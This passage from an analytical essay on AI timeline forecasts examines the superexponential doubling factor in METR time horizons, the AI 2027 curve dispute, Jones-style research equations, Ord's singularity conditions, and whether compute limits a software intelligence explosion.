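| One working month | 3.4 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| One working year | 7 | 21 | 28 | 38 |
| 125 working years | 14 | 31 | 56 | 112 |
| Infinite | no limit | 40 | never | never |

For the one-month horizon, d matters less than the doubling time, T. If d is 1 and T is between three and five months, the wait is 10 to 17 months, a wider range than the one in the table's first row. For a 125-year horizon, the same uncertainty about T gives a wait of 42 to 70 months, but d matters far more.

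A larger d also makes the choice of threshold matter more. Raising the threshold from 125 years to 250 adds less than a month if d is 0.9, four months if it is 1, and 15 months if it is 1.1.

### The doubling factor in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. The group's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes d as an adjustable parameter. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The forecaster chooses the time horizon such an AI would need, and the model calculates when AI will reach it.

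In this model, d applies to effort, not calendar time. Effort is measured by the logarithm of *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used for training with software efficiency. Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes a threefold increase in effective compute. If d is 0.9, the doubling after that takes an increase of 3^0.9, or about 2.7-fold, and the one after that about 2.4-fold.

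The waiting times in the table are therefore correct for this model only if effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate. Even with the same d, each doubling takes more months if chip production or investment slows. Doublings take fewer months if AI speeds up AI research, so a forecaster can set d to exactly 1 and still get horizons that grow superexponentially in calendar time.

The forecast is very sensitive to d. According to METR's January note, changing d can move the predicted date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data on what its value should be. The model's website lets visitors change d. With the default settings at the model's release, changing it from 0.92 to 1 moved the predicted date of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With parameters chosen to reproduce the AI 2027 scenario, changing it from 0.85 to 1 moved that date from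 December 2027 to November 2034.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, reported a smaller effect on his own forecast. Replacing his superexponential trend with an exponential one delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. But when he also shortened the present doubling time to about four months, the rate since AI companies began relying heavily on reinforcement learning, the exponential trend gave 2030, only one year later than his original forecast.

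He doubted, though, that he should have left the rest of the model unchanged. He had also guessed the horizon an Automated Coder needs, and that guess depended on how he interpreted very long horizons. His interpretation depended on whether he expected horizons to grow exponentially. Gelfand and Bani Mallick's objection to Draper applies here, since a parameter's meaning can change when the model's structure changes.

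### The infinite-horizon argument

The main reason for setting d below 1 is an argument about where the trend has to end up. Kwa and colleagues included a version of it in their original time-horizon paper, and the AI Futures Project relies on it heavily. It goes roughly like this:

1. An AI's time horizon depends on how long tasks take people.
2. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has no length at which it starts to fail, so its horizon is infinite.
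3. Exponential growth never reaches infinity.
4. If such an AI ever arrives, then horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

The second step is disputable. A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system, whose horizon might go from 10 years to 100 to 10,000 but would still be finite. In Ord's constant-hazard model, even a tiny chance of a fatal mistake per minute keeps an AI agent's horizon finite. Halving that chance doubles the horizon, so if the chance keeps falling exponentially, the horizon grows exponentially forever. To have an infinite horizon, the agent would have to catch and repair its own mistakes so well that its success rate levelled off above 50% as tasks got longer.

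AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that this objection uses a different definition of a horizon. If task length measures intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, there will always be tasks beyond any AI. If it measures how long people take, the AI only has to do everything people can do, at a high enough success rate and at a reasonable speed and cost.

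That reply helps, but METR's measure doesn't quite match it. METR uses a fixed 50% pass rate for AI models, even though people also fail more often as tasks get longer. It also bases a task's length only on how long successful people took. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but many good mathematicians had tried and failed, so it would be odd to call the proof a seven-year task for a mathematician. An AI model that passed half of the tasks that took successful people ten years might already be better than nearly everyone at them. On METR's definition, an AI could surpass people while its horizon was still finite.

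Even if every step is right, the argument doesn't establish when the acceleration begins or how strong it is. In the 14-doubling example, suppose the first seven doublings take four months each, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon still reaches infinity, but it takes 47 months to reach 125 years, compared with 31 months if d had been 0.9 from the start. Kokotajlo acknowledges that the trend could also jump to infinity. He treats a smooth curve as a reasonable way to represent uncertainty about when the jump will come.

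A more serious problem is that the argument may assume that an AI better than people at everything will arrive fairly soon, when it is supposed to predict the date. A forecaster might expect exponential growth and think that an AI with a 125-year horizon, which she expects in 56 months, could automate coding. She then learns that an AI better than people at everything would need an infinite horizon. She could conclude that growth will accelerate, or that this AI is further away than she thought. She has reason to prefer the first conclusion only if she already believed that such an AI would arrive fairly soon. Her date for automated coding needn't change in either case, because exponential growth can reach any finite horizon.

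So the infinite-horizon argument is a decent reason to think d won't be 1 forever, but it is weak evidence about d over the next 14 doublings, which are the ones that matter for the forecast.

### Whether longer tasks need new skills

A second argument applies more directly to the doublings ahead. Someone who can complete a one-month project probably has most of the skills for a two-month project, whereas going from one hour to two may require new ones. The AI 2027 write-up guessed that going from one week to one year might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each jump is roughly six doublings, and 0.9^6 is 0.53, so the guess matches a d of 0.9. AI Futures Project later added that long tasks have more in common with one another than short tasks do, so an AI model that gets good at some of them should improve on the others at about the same time.

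In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal doubted this even for people. An amateur can get through a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. The problem could be worse for AI models, because they learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of long tasks.

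Both sides are relying on intuition. The closest thing to a test is Fithian's estimate of how difficulty rises with task length, which was close to a straight line for tasks longer than 30 minutes. If doublings were already getting easier near the top of METR's range, the line should have started to flatten there. But the longest task took about 30 hours, and the argument is mostly about tasks that would take months or years.

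Kokotajlo leaned against treating the speed-up in horizon growth since 2024 as evidence that d is below 1, even though that reading would have supported his own view. Progress on other benchmarks also sped up, including some where nobody expects superexponential growth, and the expansion of reinforcement learning explains all of these speed-ups. He expected growth to slow again once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute. He still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that the trend was starting to shoot towards infinity.

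### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

The timelines model behind AI 2027 forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, much faster and more cheaply. One of its two methods extended METR's 80% horizons from 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave 45% weight to a superexponential version in which each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

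The write-up described this curve in words, and titotal worked out the equation. With t in months and before any allowance for AI speeding up research, it is

horizon = 15 minutes · (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

The bracket reaches zero after 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite, whatever its starting value. Even with a starting horizon of a nanosecond and a threshold of a trillion years, the superhuman coder would arrive before the end of 2029. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

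The curve also made a large disagreement between the forecasters matter less to the forecast date. Lifland thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of ten years, and a co-author thought a month and a half was enough. With the same starting values, getting from the lower threshold to the higher one takes 28 months under exponential growth and about eight months with d at 0.9.

titotal's best criticism is that the model drew many of its parameters at random but fixed d at 0.9 in every superexponential run, with no explanation of why it should be 10% and not 5% or 20%. This comes close to being a hidden subjective input. Readers could see the number, but the write-up didn't present it as one defensible choice among several. titotal also fitted a different accelerating curve that matched the past equally well and gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, by which time the 10% curve is infinite.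 A revision of the model in mid-2025 replaced the fixed value of d with a distribution.

In its reply, AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and that its case for superexponential growth had been underdeveloped, but it maintained its main point. After more thought, Lifland considered 45% too low, for the two reasons already described. He had earlier accepted that the exact superexponential function was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible.

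The most direct correction fixed a bug that titotal had found in how the model interpolated AI's effect on research speed. This fix didn't involve d, and it delayed the median by nine months. Together with other improvements, some of them prompted by a second critic, Peter Johnson, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

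AI Futures Project also published figures showing that the choice of curve, which critics argued about most, was important but had a smaller effect than the equations for research. With every parameter at its median, the AI 2027 method gave January 2027 for superexponential growth and September 2028 for exponential growth, a difference of 20 months. The newer model, which is also superexponential, gives December 2031. The project attributes about four of the five years between the two superexponential forecasts to changes in how it modelled research automation, computing power and labour.

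### Forecasts that depend less on d

The AI Futures Project has since changed its dates, though d remains unsettled. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Its reasons include METR's newer task suite, results for newly released AI models, and a present doubling time shorter than the earlier 5.5 months.

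Another response is to stop using time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and d is not among them. Kwa thought time horizon was too poorly defined to estimate d reliably. He ruled out superexponential growth in capabilities to be conservative, and his median date for AI automating 99% of AI research and development was still 2032. His milestone differs from the Automated Coder, so the dates aren't directly comparable, and he calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses". Still, the result shows that a forecast of drastic change within a decade doesn't require d to be below 1.

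In August 2026 AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon, partly because disagreement about superexponential growth led to "vastly different predictions". One is AI companies' revenue. The other, which the project prefers, is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

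Because the target is much closer, d affects the wait much less. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the wait would be 18 months, and if each took 10% more, it would be 25 months. The same two values of d gave 31 and 112 months for a 125-year horizon.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made the authors somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent methods, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices.

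Uplift is also hard to measure. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but employees of an AI company may well overestimate uplift. Kokotajlo's method gives 33 months if today's uplift is 1.2 and 13 months if it is 4, so the forecast date now depends more on today's uplift than on d.

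## Equations for how research produces further progress

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved more when it changed its research equations than when it changed its horizon curve. Research equations relate research effort to the progress it produces. Many of the ones used in AI forecasting are derived from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Two exponents in his equation determine whether AI progress can feed on itself.

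### Romer's equation and Jones's

Let A be the level of technology and L the number of researchers. Paul Romer's earlier model, from 1990, has

dA/dt = δ · L · A

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL. A fixed research force therefore keeps technology growing exponentially forever, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate.

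Jones added two exponents:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

The first, λ, is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The second, β, is above 0 and represents ideas getting harder to find. As technology advances, the same number of researchers improves it by a smaller percentage. Economists call Jones's equation a *semi-endogenous* growth equation because research drives growth, but growth slows unless the number of researchers keeps rising. Romer's equation is the special case of Jones's in which λ is 1 and β is 0.

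Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. If the number of researchers stays constant, each doubling of technology cuts its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.5, so the next doubling takes 41% longer. For technology to keep doubling at a steady pace, the number of researchers has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ), or 1.78, with each doubling. The inverse ratio, λ/β, is called the *returns to research*. It is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, which is 1.2 in this example.

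### Replacing the researchers with AI

Toby Ord, who proposed the constant-hazard model, explains how forecasters turn this into a model of AI improving itself. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out, A becomes a measure of software efficiency, meaning how much AI labour each unit of computing power supplies. If AI does all the research, the research force is L = C · A, where C is the computing power it runs on. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

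dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, this is the general growth equation from the toy example, with exponent φ = 1 + λ − β. When λ is larger than β, the exponent is above 1 and A reaches infinity at a finite date. Forecasters use the term *software intelligence explosion* for a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software on fixed hardware.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the research force has to grow 1.78-fold with each doubling of efficiency for the doublings to keep the same pace. A doubling of efficiency now doubles the research force, which is more than enough, so the next doubling comes sooner. If β is 0.7 instead, the research force would have to grow 2.24-fold, so doubling it isn't enough and the next doubling takes longer.

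The doubling factor from the previous section is 2^(β − λ). In the first case, each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, and the model reaches infinity after about 15 times the length of the first doubling. In the second, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last, and the model does not reach infinity in finite time. With Romer's exponents, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after twice the length of the first doubling.

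Some papers use r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, as Ord does. Others, such as *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), use it for the ratio λ/β. In the first case above, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2. Both cross 1 where λ equals β, but their other values aren't interchangeable.

The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth explodes, but not how soon. A ratio of 1.2 could come from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.83, in which case the model reaches infinity in about 9 times as long as the first doubling takes. It could also come from a λ of 0.3 and a β of 0.25, in which case it takes about 29 times as long. Erdil and colleagues show that when research input and technology have both grown exponentially, the ratio can be estimated from the data but the two exponents can't be estimated separately. A forecaster who wants a date then needs another source for λ.

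Setting L equal to C · A is also a large assumption. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, traces the disagreement between two leading economic views of AI and science to whether AI belongs in their equations for producing knowledge at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that Jones's form treats quantity as a substitute for quality, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation also leaves out computing power for experiments, which may be a separate input that AI labour can't replace.

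### Estimates of the returns to research

Published estimates of λ/β for software fall on both sides of 1. Erdil and colleagues estimated it for five fields. Tadepalli estimated it for how cheaply AI models can do a fixed task, and compared his result with others published in 2025 by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, and Ho and Whitfill. Most of the ranges are 90% or 95% intervals.

| Field | Source | Central estimate | Range |
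| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
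| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Several software fields | Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 |

If λ is 0.6, the lowest central estimate means that each doubling takes 9% longer than the last. With the highest, the equation reaches infinity in about four times as long as the first doubling takes. So even a forecaster who is certain of Jones's equation can get very different answers depending on which published estimate they use.

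The estimation method can also determine whether the result is above or below 1. A common shortcut divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research input, which is exact if both have been growing at constant rates. For Stockfish, a free chess program, efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, so the shortcut gives 2.4. Erdil and colleagues fitted Jones's equation to the full record, including a jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, and got 0.83. Their standard error was 0.15, so the true value could be above 1, but it is very unlikely to be 2.4.

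The shortcut gave the higher figure in their other four software fields too, though for computer vision the difference was tiny. Tadepalli's 1.07 comes from the same shortcut. He divided efficiency growth of 0.92 a year, in log units, by growth of 0.86 in research staff. The correction is usually downward, and even a 10% reduction would bring his figure below 1.

His figure for efficiency growth pools four estimates (1.17, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.09), which individually imply returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. The last is so low partly because of an issue with functional form. A forecaster who represents efficiency by a single number A assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale. But Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, attributed most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 to changes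 that help more at larger scales. Only about 2.6-fold of the total 6,930-fold gain was independent of scale. In a software intelligence explosion, computing power is supposed to stay fixed, and it isn't clear how much of the scale-dependent progress would continue without growth in scale.

### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Jones's equation has more support than most of the curves that forecasters fit to AI trends. The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). In its data, US research input grew by 5.15% a year between 1948 and 2014, or about thirtyfold. Total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital, grew an average of 1.41% a year. If Romer's equation were right, productivity growth would also have risen thirtyfold, from about 0.2% a year to about 5%, but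 nothing like that happened.

Assuming a λ of 1, Bloom and his co-authors estimated a β of 3.1. To keep growth steady, research input would then have to rise almost ninefold each time productivity doubled. Ruling out Romer's equation helps AI forecasting by removing the version in which AI researchers would guarantee an explosion.

Erdil and colleagues also recommend Jones's equation on theoretical grounds, wherever exponentially growing research should eventually produce exponentially growing technology. Jones suggested that economies have grown this way, with better technology supporting a larger population and therefore more researchers.

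The US data are less informative about the exponents than the length of the record suggests. When Erdil and colleagues fitted both exponents to the data, they estimated β at 5.4 and λ at 1.3, with standard errors of about 2.5 and 0.8. Research input and productivity had risen so closely together that 67 years of data were only as informative as about three independent observations for separating the two exponents. The researchers couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research has no effect on productivity, and they concluded that the data provide only weak evidence that this measure of research matters.

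The measure of research input is probably at fault, since hardly anyone believes that research has no effect. Bloom and his co-authors divided investment in intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated men, which is a rough way to count the people whose work raises productivity. The evidence still counts against Romer's equation, because growth didn't rise with the measured research input. The weak result also gives forecasters little reason to trust any particular value of β. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier studies of how ideas are produced, whose estimates range from 0.10 to 0.85 for one exponent and from 0.02 to 1.44 for the other.

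An estimate for the whole economy also probably doesn't apply to software. The US data imply returns of 0.25 to 0.32, far below the point at which AI research would explode, whereas most software estimates are above 1.

The biggest limitation is that the record covers so little progress. US productivity rose about 2.5-fold over those 66 years, which is only 1.3 doublings, while forecasts of an intelligence explosion can involve dozens. Computer vision efficiency doubled about 13 times between 2012 and 2022, but Erdil and colleagues had only the average rate for that field, so they couldn't test the shape of the equation.

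Theory and data count heavily against Romer's equation and give decent support to diminishing returns of some kind. They give much less reason to prefer Jones's equation to another equation with the same slope over the range economists have observed.

### Growth that accelerates without reaching infinity

Ord asked what happens if the speed of progress is some other function of technology, f(A). Since f(A) is the speed, the time needed for a small gain dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way from today's level, A₀, gives the date of the singularity:

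t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the sum is finite, A reaches infinity on that date. If it is infinite, A never does, however fast it grows.

When f(A) is a power of A, as in Jones's equation, growth is faster than exponential only if the exponent is above 1. The sum is then finite, so A reaches a singularity. Other functions can produce faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. If f(A) is A · log A, for example, A eventually outgrows any exponential, but the sum is infinite and A never blows up.

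With a power law, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same percentage, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With A · log A, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1/n, 1/(n + 1), 1/(n + 2) and so on. These times also approach zero, but they add up to an infinite total.

The table compares an exponential, the power law with exponent 1.1 from the first worked case, and an A · log A curve. All three start at 1 and have the same first doubling time, which is the table's unit of time. The A · log A curve is scaled so that its second doubling, like the power law's, takes 7% less time than its first.

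| Time | Exponential | A · log A | Power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 56 | 59 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 17,600 | about 65,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | about 67 million | infinite |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 9 trillion | infinite |

After nearly six doublings, the two accelerating curves are only about 6% apart, so no realistic measurement could distinguish them. Ord concludes more generally that whether growth is heading for a singularity depends on how f(A) behaves as A grows without limit, while a measurement covers only a short range of A. Returns above 1 today are some evidence for an explosion, but they can't confirm it without strong assumptions about the functional form.

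For most forecasts, though, the choice between these two curves matters little. They reach a 10,000-fold improvement at times 9.0 and 9.6, while the exponential reaches it at 13.3. The date depends much more on whether growth accelerates than on whether the acceleration ends in a singularity.

Ord gives one way that A · log A could arise. If each of A AI researchers benefits slightly from the others' work, so that each contributes in proportion to log A, their combined progress is proportional to A · log A. He concedes that this is a narrow possibility, because ideas getting harder to find could easily push growth back below A · log A.

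The result also depends on what A measures. Chess ratings have risen roughly linearly. Because ratings measure the odds of beating a fixed opponent on a logarithmic scale, those odds have risen roughly exponentially. Taking logarithms turns exponential growth into linear growth, but it can't remove a singularity, because A and log A reach infinity on the same date.

Other changes of scale can remove an infinite value. Ord compares the METR time horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a system's success rate reaches 100%. An AI model could have an infinite horizon on METR's tasks and still lack abilities that those tasks don't test. This further weakens the infinite-horizon argument, because other measures of ability may stay finite even if horizons become infinite.

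### Research that comes in cycles

All these equations treat progress as continuous, but AI research comes in cycles. Developers have to design, train and test an improved system before it can help with the next one. Ord found that these cycles make a singularity much harder to reach.

If every cycle takes the same time, only finitely many happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A stays finite no matter how much it gains per cycle. For example, if each cycle adds A², A grows as a double exponential, whereas growth at a rate of A² in continuous time would produce a singularity.

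By his theorem for cycles of varying length, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time and the gains from those cycles add up without limit. For example, if the nth cycle takes 1/n years, infinitely many cycles don't fit into a finite time, so there is no singularity even if each one multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years, they do fit, and a gain of only 1/n per cycle is enough for a singularity.

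In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and the faster computers then double the speed of the researchers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so computer speed becomes infinite after four years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycles could become arbitrarily short. New chip-making methods take decades to develop, and better ways of training a model take months. An AI agent might revise the software around it in seconds, but that affects only a small part of what makes it good at research. If cycles stop getting shorter and each still improves A by the same percentage, A settles into fast exponential growth and later levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

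A numerical example suggests how much a minimum cycle length changes a forecast. Suppose each cycle doubles A, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Without a minimum, A becomes infinite after 120 months. If no cycle can take less than a month, A has grown about 17 million-fold after 110 months and doubles every month from then on. With a minimum of three months, the same increase takes about a year longer. A minimum always prevents the singularity, but it substantially delays large gains only if it is close to the length of today's cycles.

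Ord doesn't present his result as reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### Research equations from 2026

Several economists have recently changed the structure of Jones's equation instead of re-estimating its exponents. Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

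His condition for efficiency is the familiar one that returns must exceed 1, and a second condition, for capability, must also hold. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and about half of his simulated cases explode. Requiring both conditions can only make an explosion less likely than requiring the first alone.

In Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty's apple-picking model, as Tadepalli describes it, research ideas are like apples at different heights, and an AI system can pick only those below a certain height. The model treats AI labour as abundant, so the limit on progress is how high AI can reach. In Jones's equation, by contrast, adding more copies of the same AI always speeds up research, even if none of them can reach the harder ideas.

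*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds sources of feedback to the equation. Progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. A podcast summary, *Will AI transform economic growth?*, lists three feedback loops that strengthen one another, through software, hardware and general technology.

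As a simplified case, suppose AI does all the research on both software and hardware, and its labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by hardware efficiency. If the two sectors have the same λ, growth explodes when their returns add up to more than 1. Returns of 0.7 in software and 0.5 in hardware would therefore be enough for an explosion, even though growth in either sector alone would slow down over time. This example ignores the time needed to build chip factories, so it exaggerates how quickly hardware could respond.

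In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and only 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists put the threshold for fully explosive growth at 13% of tasks. That figure depends on a Cobb–Douglas equation for combining tasks, which rules out bottlenecks from work that only people can do. The economists acknowledge next to the figure that such bottlenecks are important, but they argue that fast enough automation of new tasks could overcome them. The article adds that growth close to the threshold may take many decades to become explosive.

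Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists try to rely less on any one equation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They work through a series of simple models and split the feedback from AI to AI research into separate elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill say the most uncertain effect is that of better AI models on the speed of algorithmic progress, and they call their estimates "very loose". They think progress might accelerate and then fizzle out for lack of data, computing power or experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any such limit overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

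Measuring an elasticity today requires fewer assumptions than choosing an equation for all future levels of technology, but forecasting with it still requires assuming how it will change as AI improves. If the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to A stays constant, the result is again a power law, and a value above 1 leads to a singularity. If it falls below 1 as A rises and stays there, the acceleration ends. Ord recommends tracking both the elasticity's current value and how it has been changing.

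## Compute and researchers in AI research

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Jones's equation, in the form Ord uses for AI, includes the number of researchers but not computing power. But if an AI company replaced its staff with millions of copies of an AI and couldn't get more chips, its progress would depend on how well extra thinking could make up for the experiments it lacked the computing power to run.

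Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, σ is the percentage by which a cost-minimising firm raises its compute per worker. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A *CES function* (for "constant elasticity of substitution") assumes that σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

F = (γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

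Here F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula is undefined, so its limit, the Cobb–Douglas equation F = K^γ · L^(1 − γ), takes its place.

Suppose the weights are equal, both inputs start at 1, and only labour grows. Research effort then rises by these factors:

| Growth in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
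| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 17 | 32 | 266 |
| 1 million-fold | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| Without limit | 2 | 512 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be very high. At σ = 0.9 it is 512, and a tenfold increase in labour gives nearly the same result as at σ = 1.

The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds instead of one-half, the ceiling at σ = 0.9 falls from 512 to 38.

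### When better software is enough for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES function into Jones's equation. In the notation of the previous section, software efficiency A grows at the rate

dA/dt = θ · A^(1 − β) · F(K, L)^λ

where θ is a constant. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers, so L eventually grows in proportion to A, while the amount of hardware stays fixed. A software intelligence explosion then requires:

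| Elasticity | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ = 1 | (1 − γ) · λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

If σ is above 1, labour eventually contributes so much that the fixed compute hardly matters. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, and the usual condition applies (returns to research, λ/β, must exceed 1).

If σ is 1, fixed compute slows progress but never stops it. Doubling AI labour multiplies research effort by only 2^(1 − γ), so returns have to exceed 1/(1 − γ). In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guessed that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, which in a competitive market would make γ two-thirds. Returns would then have to exceed 3, which only SAT solvers do in the previous section's table of estimates.

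If σ is below 1, research effort hits its ceiling and more AI labour adds almost nothing. Growth can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances (a negative β). But in that case, a fixed number of human researchers would produce an explosion even without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, and Jones's equation excludes it.

These conditions describe what happens as A grows without limit. Over a shorter range, a σ just above 1 and a σ just below 1 give similar forecasts. Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.25, the weights are equal, and efficiency starts out growing at a pace of one doubling a year when AI takes over the research:

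| σ | 1,000-fold gain | Infinite efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5.8 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 | 8.4 years | 29 years |
| 0.9 | 9.6 years | never |
| 0.5 | 18 years | never |

Lowering σ from 1 to 0.9 removes the singularity but delays the 1,000-fold gain by only about 14 months. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 delays the gain by almost nine more years. For most forecasts, how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1.

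### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 firm-years, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and research compute for the research it wants to do. With a CES function, this implies

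ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. A regression of compute per employee on relative prices therefore gives σ directly. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and researchers appear to be strong substitutes.

The researchers then tried a different input. As companies train larger models, they may also need larger experiments, in which case the amount of compute matters less than how many experiments close to the size of the largest models it can pay for. Whitfill and Wu defined this number as

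E = x · K/T

where T is the compute used for training and x allows for learning from smaller runs. A company with equal amounts of research and training compute can run one full-size experiment. If it can learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, it can run 1,000.

Replacing K with E in the CES function adds the logarithm of T to the regression and lowers the estimate of σ to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A CES function doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make experiments and researchers perfect complements, so adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

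The two specifications lead to different conclusions from the same spending data. Over the period, wages fell as a share of the companies' research costs, while compute's share rose. One specification uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages, so compute's growing share implies that companies were substituting it for researchers. The other uses the price of a full-size experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Under that specification, the growing share suggests that companies couldn't easily replace compute with researchers.

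### The missing data on research compute

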